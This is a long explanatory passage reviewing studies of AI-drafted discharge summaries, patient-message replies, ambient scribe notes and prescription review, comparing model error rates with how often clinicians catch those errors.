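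| Average rating | Doctor alone | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the notes more concise but less complete, which could be a reasonable trade-off in a busy emergency department. Correctness also fell, which is more worrying because it suggests that doctors introduced more errors than they removed.

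That conclusion would be too strong, because the raters saw each draft six times, once alongside each doctor's notes, and may have started to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited and unedited drafts no longer differed significantly in completeness or correctness. This smaller analysis could have missed a small difference, but the raters also agreed less about correctness than about anything else they rated.

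An average rating can also hide the most valuable edits. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and five of the six doctors deleted them from the draft. If this raised the correctness rating of their notes on that case from 1 to 5, the average across all 50 cases would rise by only about 0.07, the same amount by which editing seemed to lower it. A hospital that abandoned editing because of the averages would send out the summary with that error in it.

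The doctor who missed the splint was the least experienced of the six. One error by one doctor is weak evidence, but it is a reason to measure error-catching rates separately for junior staff, who often write discharge notes.

The drafts also contained six omissions. The doctors' unaided notes left out the same items 21 times out of 36, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that the items were not critical. It could equally mean that doctors overlook the same things the model leaves out, and so would be unlikely to notice when a draft omits them. The audit did not count how many of the omissions the doctors restored.

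For five of the six doctors, the edited note was closer to the draft than to the note they had written without help. The sixth changed the drafts much more, and it is unclear from the study whether this doctor caught more errors or preferred a different style. Median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32, but the doctors were seeing each case for the second time, which probably made them faster.

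### Citations in the NYU drafts

Since their study, Small and colleagues have worked with Epic to add citations that link facts in the drafts to the clinical notes behind them. They expect this to make fact-checking more efficient, but they don't report how often doctors open the citations or whether doctors catch more errors with them. Newer models have also made the layers of summaries unnecessary, so comparing error rates before and after the citations were added wouldn't isolate the citations' effect.

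The people who checked facts about threatened animals did well with a few source passages, which is some reason for optimism, but they had a specific answer to check. A doctor with a full page of prose has to decide which citations to open, even if every one of them supports its sentence. In the furosemide example, both citations would lead to real notes, and the doctor would see the mistake only by opening both and comparing the dates.

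A team could test whether citations help residents catch errors by planting the same errors in drafts with and without citations and giving residents three minutes to edit each draft. The team should count misordered events, wrong abbreviations and invented details separately, because citations may help with only some of them.

### Ten weeks of live use at Stanford

The NYU and Seoul doctors edited notes about past patients. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot in which doctors were responsible for the patients and could ignore the drafts.

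Stanford built MedAgentBrief around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every night the software drafted a hospital course for each patient on a 24-bed unit, and the doctors received the drafts by email in the morning. Like NYU's tool, it works in several steps. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* found that this workflow captured more of the important facts than a single prompt did, with every model tested. So whether extra steps are harmful depends on what each one does to the text.

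Over ten weeks in 2025, the unit discharged 384 patients, and its 11 doctors used the model's text for 219 of them (57%). They also gave feedback on 100 drafts as they stood before editing, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts, potential for mild harm in 11 and for moderate harm in one.

The draft with potential for moderate harm said that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had finished a nine-day course and was now taking them to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. The statement about the switch was accurate, but a reader could conclude that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later judged that the draft posed no risk.

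These ratings are encouraging, but they come mostly from drafts that doctors used. Doctors rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used and only 12 of the 165 they didn't. If they ignored some drafts because those drafts were poor, the ratings leave out many of the worst ones. The true error counts may also be higher, because doctors could report only the errors they noticed. The ratings apply to the unedited drafts, so they don't show how many errors remained in the summaries that doctors signed.

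Computer logs showed that the doctors saved at most three minutes per summary, though they thought they were saving more than ten. Two of the seven doctors with earlier data took longer than before. The researchers think the doctors overestimated the savings because revising a draft feels like less work than writing one. Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, but the pilot had no comparison group.

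A small time saving may be good for oversight, because it suggests that the doctors didn't just sign the drafts unchanged. Drafts can also include details the doctor might have missed. April Liang, a hospital doctor who worked on the study, described one that mentioned a patient's anaemia, which she hadn't been fully aware of. It wasn't the reason for the stay, but the family doctor needed to know about it.

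Stanford kept using MedAgentBrief for another six months, then switched it off in April 2026 because its electronic health record vendor was about to introduce a similar tool. The pilot's safety ratings don't apply to the replacement, and the researchers plan to develop a way to evaluate vendors' tools.

According to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026), NHS England's tool for drafting discharge letters is already in use at two London hospital trusts. Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) reports that the British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs want more evidence of its safety before NHS England rolls it out nationally. Most of the family doctors who receive these letters never see the hospital's full notes, so they have little chance of catching what the signing doctor missed.

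## Replies to patient messages: how many planted errors doctors catch

When a patient writes in through a hospital's website or app, the doctor may have only a few lines from which to judge whether the problem is urgent, whereas a doctor who edits a discharge summary has usually seen the patient that day. Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, reports that patients wrote 153% more of these messages in 2025 than in 2020.

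Many hospitals now use software that drafts replies to patient messages. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how Epic's version worked at a hospital in Groningen. GPT-3.5 sorted each message into one of four categories, such as test results or medications. GPT-4 then wrote a draft using a prompt for that category, the message, and a few facts from the chart, including allergies and current drugs. The doctor could start from the draft or from a blank page. The software didn't let anyone send a draft without opening it, but a doctor could still open a draft and send it without checking it.

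### Four wrong drafts among eighteen

Biro, Handley and colleagues measured how well doctors check such drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They asked 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington to each review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 simulated patient messages. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which Medical Economics lists in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

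The most dangerous draft concerned a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill without prompt treatment. Ketoacidosis often causes vomiting and stomach pain, and the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses.

| Error in the draft | Physicians who corrected it | Catch rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a child's ketoacidosis as a stomach bug | 5 of 20 | 25% (11% to 47%) |
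| Overlooks urgent signs of a possible blood clot | about 7 of 20 | 35% (18% to 57%) |
| Gives outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | about 7 of 20 | 35% (18% to 57%) |
| Misspells the name of a drug | about 7 of 20 | 35% (18% to 57%) |

Only the first count is exact. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed 66.6% of the wrong drafts. If 15 physicians missed the ketoacidosis and at least 13 missed each of the others, the average can be that low only if the other three counts are all very close to 13. (Even then it comes to 67.5%, so the published figures don't fit together perfectly.)

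Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft unchanged. The others who missed the error, four to eight per draft, edited the text but left the error in.

Only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four drafts. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts, 75% considered them safe to use and 70% considered them accurate. Since 19 physicians had sent at least one error and 15 called the drafts safe, at least 14 did both.

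Those 14 weren't being unreasonable, since most of the drafts were fine and a doctor may call a draft safe on the assumption that a competent person will read it before it goes out. But they had no way of knowing what they had missed, and in a real inbox a doctor may learn of a mistake only if the patient writes back or gets worse.

The catch rates measure how well review works as a safeguard. Every physician worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how much the drafts impaired their judgement. Without the drafts, some might still have read the child's message and suspected a stomach bug instead of ketoacidosis, and some might have given the same outdated vaccine advice.

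### Would doctors catch more in a real inbox?

Only 20 physicians took part, so the true catch rates could be much higher or lower than the measured ones, as the wide intervals in the table show. The small number of planted errors is at least as big a limitation. Catch rates in the children's emergency department varied widely with the type of error, so a different set of four errors could have produced quite different rates here.

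The patients weren't real, so some physicians may have read less carefully than they would at work, which would make the measured catch rates too low. But the physicians knew that researchers would look at their replies, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The physicians also had no history with these patients and no real chart to consult, which probably lowered the rates. A family doctor who remembers that a child has been losing weight might think of diabetes at once. But the lack of background can't be the whole explanation, because the child's message described textbook signs of ketoacidosis and 15 physicians still missed it.

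The high error rate probably had the opposite influence. Two drafts in nine were wrong, which should have weakened the low-prevalence effect. Real drafts are probably wrong less often. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with invented cancer patients in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Dangerous drafts are probably rarer still with newer models. Biro and colleagues suspect that even in their experiment, the long runs of good drafts made the physicians less vigilant.

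It is unclear which of these effects is larger, and it may depend on the error. Access to the chart would help a doctor notice a wrong drug name, but it would be less help in noticing an emergency that the patient's message already describes.

A hospital could measure its doctors' catch rate with real patients, real charts and a realistic number of errors by planting an occasional error in a live draft. If the doctor pressed "send" with the error still there, the software would stop the reply and point it out. This would take a little of the doctor's time, but it would also give doctors feedback they otherwise lack.

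### How much of a draft a clinician would keep

Fixing a draft takes time even when nothing in it is dangerous. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much editing clinicians at Dartmouth's hospital system would have to do. The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians, set aside 144,000 for training models, and drew their tests from the rest. The hospital did not use drafts for live messages, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the study as examining a portal that uses AI to draft replies. Nobody timed a clinician editing a draft.

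The researchers instead compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. They split the clinician's reply into sentences, and a small model trained for the purpose searched the draft for content that matched each one. A sentence with no match counts as an addition that the clinician would have to make. Whatever remains in the draft at the end counts as deletions. With M matches, A additions and D deletions, the score is an F1:

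2M ÷ (2M + A + D)

Suppose a clinician would have written five sentences, and the draft has twelve, two of which match the clinician's. The clinician has to add three sentences and delete ten, so the score is 4 ÷ 17, or 0.24.

That is close to the best result in the study. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages when its prompt listed the elements of a good reply. Small models averaged at most 0.15 against replies that clinicians had actually sent. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the best scores as 25% to 26% less editing.

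A score of 0.24 doesn't necessarily mean the draft saved time. In the example, the clinician writes two fewer sentences but reads twelve. If writing a sentence takes 15 seconds and reading one takes 3 (both invented figures), the draft saves 30 seconds of writing but adds 36 seconds of reading, not counting time spent deleting text or opening the chart.

The score can also make drafts look worse than they are, because it measures how closely a draft matches one clinician's reply, as if that were the only right answer. When the researchers scored one clinician's reply as if it were a draft for another clinician, the score was only 0.24. A clinician who receives a sensible draft in someone else's style may send it without editing it. So the study is better evidence of how much clinicians' replies differ than of how many edits they would make in practice.

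The differences in content between the models' drafts and clinicians' replies are more worrying. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special training or prompts did so in 2% of their drafts. Those models included a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The draft said that she might need to change her diet because of the drug, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

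A reviewer could check every sentence of that draft and find nothing false, because the error is a missing question. To notice it, the reviewer has to think about the patient's message afresh. The ketoacidosis draft had the same flaw, since it omitted the urgent questions or emergency department referral that the message called for.

Seegmiller and colleagues raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms to 29% by training the small models to prefer replies with the right elements.

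### How often clinicians use the drafts

In live record systems, clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies. Hu and colleagues found 23 studies of such drafts. Seven took place in live systems, and all seven used GPT-4 through Epic's software. In the pilots that reported average use, clinicians used no more than 20% of drafts on average, although one pilot reached 35.8% in a later follow-up.

In one of those pilots, at Stanford, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) found no change in the time clinicians spent reading or writing (*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*). At the University of California, San Diego, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and sent longer replies (*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records*).

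Two later studies, the Groningen study and one of more than 55,000 messages at NYU Langone, compared replies that began from a draft with replies written without one. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* summarises the NYU Langone study.

| Hospital | Replies that began from the draft | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 20% | No change |
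| San Diego | Not reported | Longer reading, no change in replying |
| NYU Langone | 19.4% | 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without |
| Groningen | 58% | 153 seconds with a draft, 157 without (not statistically significant) |

Groningen looks like an exception, but in more than half of the replies that began from a draft, the doctor kept less than a tenth of it. Only 227 of 919 replies, or 25%, kept more than that. (The 153 seconds refers to these replies.)

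*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the NYU system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that clinicians never answered. If the 19.4% usage rate covers only messages that clinicians answered, they used about four of every hundred drafts.

The time savings in the last two rows may not be due to the drafts, because clinicians chose when to use them and may have used them mostly for easy messages. This matters because Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, reports that individual replies were faster when clinicians used the tool, but that adopting it was associated with longer turnaround times and no drop in after-hours work.

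Doctors can also avoid a draft's errors without finding them, if they see at a glance that the draft is poor and write their own reply. The experiment by Biro and colleagues may understate this safeguard because the physicians' task was to edit the drafts. The safeguard does little against a plausible draft with one wrong fact, which is the kind a doctor is most likely to keep.

Clinicians may have good reasons to want drafts even if they save no time. At Stanford, clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion improved, and the San Diego physicians valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point.

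### Seconds saved and seconds needed to check

The Groningen timings show that doctors have little time to check drafts. When doctors used a draft, they took a median of 53 seconds before starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds when they started from a blank page. They then spent 74 seconds writing instead of 88. The draft therefore added about 19 seconds of reading and saved about 14 seconds of writing.

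Those drafts had a median length of 53 words, which takes about 13 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. That leaves roughly six seconds to compare the draft with the patient's message or the chart. Doctors may have done some checking while they wrote, but a longer check, before or during writing, would have made using the draft slower than writing a reply from scratch.

By a rough calculation, thorough checking could take more time than the drafts save. Suppose doctors use 100 drafts, 7 of which are dangerous, and already catch a third of the dangerous ones. If an extra 30 seconds per draft were enough to catch the remaining five or so, the extra checking would take 50 minutes. At NYU's rate of 24 seconds saved per reply, the drafts would have saved only 40 minutes.

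Ten minutes of work to prevent one dangerous reply is well worth it by medical standards, but a hospital that bought the software to save time would be losing time. The dangerous drafts aren't marked, so doctors have to spend the 30 seconds on every draft. A hospital that reports large time savings should also report the share of errors its doctors catch, because the easiest way to save time is to skip the checks.

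Better drafts would ease the problem. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians judged that drafts from two hybrid systems run by their own institution would need less editing than Epic's. The comparison covered only 51 messages, and the clinicians still had occasional concerns about the medical recommendations.

Hospitals could also draft fewer replies, limiting them to messages that are likely to benefit, as the NYU researchers suggest. Scheduling is an obvious candidate, because a clinician can check a date against the calendar in seconds. There is also time to save on scheduling. Cheng (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, reports that scheduling edits took the most physician time in total, although edits about clinical interpretation took longest per message.

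The sorting would have to be accurate, though, because a scheduling message can also describe a symptom. A patient might ask to move an appointment because her leg has swollen, which may be a sign of a blood clot.

For clinical questions, Seegmiller and colleagues propose giving clinicians short prompts, rather than finished text, about what a reply might include. For the woman with nausea, the prompt could be a reminder to ask about pregnancy. This might save little time because the doctor would still have to write the reply, but there would be no fluent draft to approve.

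## AI scribes: when the signing clinician is the main safeguard

An AI scribe is software that records a visit and drafts the clinical note. A doctor checking a drafted reply to a patient can reread the patient's message, but the best check on a scribe's draft is often the clinician's own memory of the conversation. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the clinician accountable for the note's accuracy and calls for a check of every note.

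Ontario also relies on clinician review. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes tests of 20 scribes that the province had approved for its doctors. Nine invented information, such as referrals that never happened, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Officials replied that doctors must review the notes, and said they knew of no harm to patients.

### From speech to signature

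The software first turns the recording into a transcript. A language model then picks out what seems clinically relevant and writes it up under headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician edits the draft and signs it, and the note enters the patient's record.

Some errors in an AI scribe's notes originate with the interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that, in simulated visits, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into their notes. In one case, the interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language can't restore that remark by reviewing the note, however carefully.

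Speech recognition adds its own errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe working in Dutch turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plant care" and the heart drug nebivolol into "patient reports no fun". Clinicians are unlikely to sign notes with errors this obvious, but they could much more easily miss a wrong drug with a similar name or a single lost word. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, one scribe dropped the "null" from "null demyelination", which turned a normal finding into nerve damage. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England, which collected that case, found that patients are often the ones who notice such errors.

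The drafting step can go wrong even when the transcript is perfect, because the model has to judge what matters and what the speakers finally decided. The review screen can also make errors hard to see. Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, advise hospitals to separate these causes, since better microphones won't fix a drafting error. (One of the five authors works for Suki, a scribe company.)

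### Three scribes and 142 consultations

The most detailed public count of scribe errors is in *One note in three*, by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. They put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C. The set included 57 recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 simulated American visits, and 40 scenarios the team wrote. Scribe A produced two notes for each visit, which brought the total to 565 notes.

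AI models counted the errors. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for one kind of error in each of the first 11 passes and for any other errors in the last. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each checked every remaining candidate against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any candidate they could justify rejecting. A third model settled disagreements.

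This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Different passes often found the same error, and the team estimates that there were about 265 distinct errors.

The largest group concerned allergies and medication. One note halved a dose of paracetamol. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Notes from ten telephone consultations described physical examinations.

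In one visit, the clinician suggested a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and then took it back, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A treated the withdrawn suggestion as the decision and recorded "Thumb spica applied" in its note. It had received the transcript as text, so speech recognition can't have caused the error.

Scribe B made the same kind of mistake on that visit. One consultation can't show how common the problem is, but clinicians have seen similar mistakes in practice. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Some said that a draft might keep an earlier version of a patient's story unless someone restated the correction aloud.

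The test conditions probably produced some of the errors. None of the scribes had access to the patient's record, and they often invented a name or sex that the record would have supplied. One patient whose name was inaudible was recorded as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

### How the instructions changed the count

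Fox and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on their reviewers. They had Claude Opus 5 rejudge the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes, under a lenient instruction to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note enters the record.

| Reviewer | Candidate errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
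| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

So the same notes can have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on the question asked. The lenient question is closer to the one a clinician faces before signing, but it counts trivial points. The strict figure, 28%, is better read as the share of notes with a clear-cut error than as the share that needs correcting.

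Clinicians who checked samples also seem to have applied a looser standard than the strict panel. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 that she saw. But the team had mixed in 13 candidates that the panel had rated important and then rejected, and the two clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. Either the panel was too strict, or people tend to agree that a flagged error is real.

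The study has no clinician-written notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's own evaluation, by Palm and colleagues (2025), which reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

### Why 1.47% and 31% can both be right

Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 1.47%, which appears far lower than 31.3%. All seven researchers worked at Tortus AI, a London company that develops a scribe. The two studies overlap in material, since Tortus's 25 consultations come from the same British set as Composo's 57.

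Most of the gap comes from the unit. The Tortus notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and errors fall independently, the share of notes with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%

The 3.45% omission rate has a different denominator, the number of sentences in the transcript, which averaged 110 per visit. Those sentences include greetings and small talk that no note should contain, so more small talk would lower the rate without making the note more complete. The same calculation with these figures gives 98% of notes with at least one omission. Real errors tend to cluster in the same notes, so the true shares of notes with errors are probably somewhat lower.

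Errors per note are easier to compare.

| | Asgari and colleagues | Fox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Tortus AI | Composo |
| Notes | 450, from 18 experimental setups | 565, from three commercial scribes |
| Who counted | Doctors, two for each note | AI models, with clinicians checking samples |
| Headline result | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted | 31.3% of notes with an error |
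| Errors per note | 4.2, of which 0.8 major | About 0.5 distinct errors |
| Omissions as a share of errors | 90% | 23% |

The study with the more reassuring percentages found more errors per note. Some of its 18 setups did badly, which raised the average. But one of the better setups, which prompted the model to always record whether the patient had drug allergies, still had 11 major errors in 25 notes, or 0.44 per note.

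The last row of the table mostly reflects how each team counted. Doctors at Tortus checked each sentence of the transcript for relevant facts missing from the note. Composo's panel confirmed only 6.1% of the suspected omissions it reviewed, compared with 24.6% of the suspected invented facts, because people can disagree about whether a fact belongs in the note. It also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a later reader might not look.

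Tortus benefits commercially if scribes look accurate, while Composo's tools are easier to sell to people who worry that scribes are inaccurate. Composo published its prompts and findings, so anyone can repeat its method on another scribe. But outsiders can't check its figures for the three products because it withheld their names and notes.

### What clinicians do before they sign

Neither study measured how many of these errors a clinician would have caught. Evidence on that step is thinner.

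*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 health workers in Timișoara, Romania. The 56 who used generative AI for documents at least weekly said they checked an average of 70.3% of its outputs line by line. Thirty-six of them (64.3%) had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Most used ChatGPT rather than an AI scribe, to write letters and discharge summaries. People may also overstate how carefully they check.

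Even if the 70.3% figure is accurate and careful readers catch every error in the outputs they check, about 30% of all errors would get through, assuming the unchecked outputs are as error-prone as the rest. If careful readers catch only a third of the errors in what they check, as doctors did with the drafted replies to patients, 77% of all errors would get through.

Users who trusted the tools more also checked less (a correlation of −0.31). The survey can't show which came first. Trust may lead people to skip checks, but people who skip checks also find fewer errors, so they have less reason to lose trust.

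The edits themselves are a more direct record. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and signed versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at Irvine. They sorted the edited sentences into 713 groups, some of which involved several topics.

| What the edit concerned | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
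| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Names, pronouns and other identifying details | 8.8% |

One clinician corrected the dose of an epilepsy drug taken twice a day, changing "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID". Others softened "due to" to "likely due to". These edits changed the meaning of the notes as well as the wording. The edits to names and pronouns also suggest that identity errors occur in real clinics as well as in Composo's test.

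The researchers chose only notes that someone had edited, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often clinicians sign a draft without editing it. They also had no recordings and did not check whether the signed notes were correct. A changed dose could be a correction, a detail the clinician never said aloud, or a new mistake.

The clinicians in the interview study gave reasons for such changes. Scribes had recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's and picked up a nurse's question about another patient's chemotherapy. Some clinicians had begun to describe their findings aloud during the examination so that the software would record them. The interviewees were mostly frequent users who had volunteered, so they may be more careful than their colleagues.

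### Missing facts and fading memory

Omissions are harder for the signing clinician to notice than false additions. A clinician who reads "Thumb spica applied" can ask whether they did that, but if the note leaves out a penicillin allergy, they have to remember it from the visit with nothing on the page to remind them. A doctor checking a discharge summary could search the chart for what is missing. After a scribed visit, the only full source is a recording or a transcript nearly four times as long as the note.

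Studies that ask physicians to assess their own notes can miss omissions, because a physician who has forgotten a remark can't report that the note lacks it. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026) at UC Davis Health, physicians reviewed 356 of their own drafts and reported omissions in 18% of them, though the true rate is probably higher. According to SmarterArticles, the physicians rated errors in 19 drafts (5.3%) as a serious or imminent risk.

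Software has trouble with missing facts too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the Composo study, tested AI models that compare a note with its transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the error was a missing fact. They did better when they first listed the transcript's facts and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones.

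Clinicians check these notes mainly against their own memory, so it matters how soon they sign. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients in a day, two of them with sore wrists. If she signs each note before the next patient comes in, she will probably remember changing her mind about the splint. If she signs all 20 that evening, "Thumb spica applied" fits what she half remembers, and reading it may replace the rest of the memory. NHS England asks for review "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review" but sets no limit in hours.

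Prompt signing matters most for checking facts that the patient only said aloud. A doctor who signs a week late can still see that a telephone visit couldn't have included an examination, or that the name doesn't match the chart.

Fox and colleagues propose a study of which errors clinicians catch when reviewing at realistic speed. The study could also test the effect of delay by having clinicians see actors playing patients, then review the drafts either immediately or two days later, in random order. The clinicians would have to conduct the visits themselves, because someone who only reads a transcript has no memory of the visit that could fade.

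### After the recording is gone

Clinics usually delete the recording soon after the visit. EverHealth, a scribe vendor, deletes the audio as soon as the clinician finalises the note. The Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days and that Microsoft's Dragon Copilot stores them for up to 90 days. UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days. CPCMG, a medical group, deletes both audio and transcripts after 30 days, according to its *Ambient Documentation (Abridge)*.

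There are good reasons to delete the recording of a medical visit, which is very sensitive and may include relatives or other patients. But each deletion also removes a way to investigate an error.

| What the clinic still has | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Audio, transcript, draft and signed note | Which step introduced the error |
| Transcript, draft and signed note | Whether the draft matched the transcript, but not whether the transcript matched the speech |
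| Draft and signed note | What the clinician changed, but not whether the change was right |
| Signed note only | Whether the note conflicts with other records |

The Irvine researchers were in the third position, so they couldn't say how many of the edits were corrections. If only the signed note remains, an omitted allergy leaves no trace unless the patient mentions it again.

If a patient spots an error in a letter a month after the visit, the recording may already have been deleted. NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion once a patient has asked for their records, but that helps only if the request arrives before then.

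The same NHS England guidance lets organisations delete the recording and transcript after sign-off, or keep both longer if they need them to check the scribe's safety and accuracy. A clinic could use that exception to keep recordings from a small random sample of visits and have someone compare them with the signed notes. This would measure the errors that remain after review, which none of these studies did. A lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* recommends storing drafts and system logs separately from the medical record, so that clinicians don't have to skip over them when reading it.

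## Medication review: when the model checks the clinician

A clinician who signs an AI scribe's note is checking the software's work. In medication review, the model can instead check a person's prescription for mistakes. MEDIC already does this when it flags typed directions, but the systems in this section also assess whether a drug suits the patient.

Errors by a model that checks prescriptions have different effects from errors by one that drafts records. If a drafting model leaves out a penicillin allergy, the omission enters the record unless someone notices. When a checking model overlooks a prescribing error, the patient is no worse off than without the software, provided that people were as careful as usual. But a false alarm can lead a clinician to change a correct prescription, and repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to ignore valid ones.

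### Ninety-one prescribing errors in Singapore

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested the arrangement on 40 complex fictional cases from 16 specialties. The cases contained 91 prescribing errors adapted from real reports at a Singapore hospital. Six pharmacists each reviewed seven or eight cases without help and a different set with the model's report attached. An answer counted as correct only if it named the drug and the problem, proposed an acceptable fix and posed no significant risk to the patient.

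The team built a retrieval system that searched drug monographs and hospital protocols. It helped four of the five models, but not the best one, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 51% of the errors without retrieval and 49% with it. The pharmacists therefore worked with Claude without retrieval.

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of errors correctly identified) | 46% | 51% | 61% |
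| Errors missed | 54% | 49% | 39% |
| Precision | 52% | 35% | 57% |
| False alarms per 100 errors (estimate) | 42 | 95 | 46 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it and is approximate, because the published scores may be averages across cases. It suggests that the pharmacists rejected most of the model's false alarms but benefited from its correct alerts. But the differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant (p = 0.38), which isn't surprising with six pharmacists.

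Pharmacists with the model caught 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, about one and a half times the share they caught alone. But their accuracy on wrong doses fell from 52% alone to 43% with the model. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between regions and that Claude's training wasn't limited to current dosing guidelines. Pharmacists may have followed bad advice about a dose, or accepted a wrong dose because the model's report didn't mention it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the pharmacists didn't record a judgement of their own before seeing the report.

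The 91 errors also came from mistakes that pharmacists had caught and reported, so errors that pharmacists usually miss are probably underrepresented. A second checker would be most useful for those errors.

### Outpatient prescriptions in China

A later crossover study used real prescriptions and found a much larger benefit. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, ran Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on a hospital's own server. The software looks up each drug by its code and adds the matching package insert to the prompt. If it finds no match, it sends the drug to a pharmacist. Adding the inserts cut the share of prescriptions for which the model hallucinated from 19.7% to 4.7%.

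Between them, two junior pharmacists reviewed each of 213 prescriptions twice, once without the model and once with it. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
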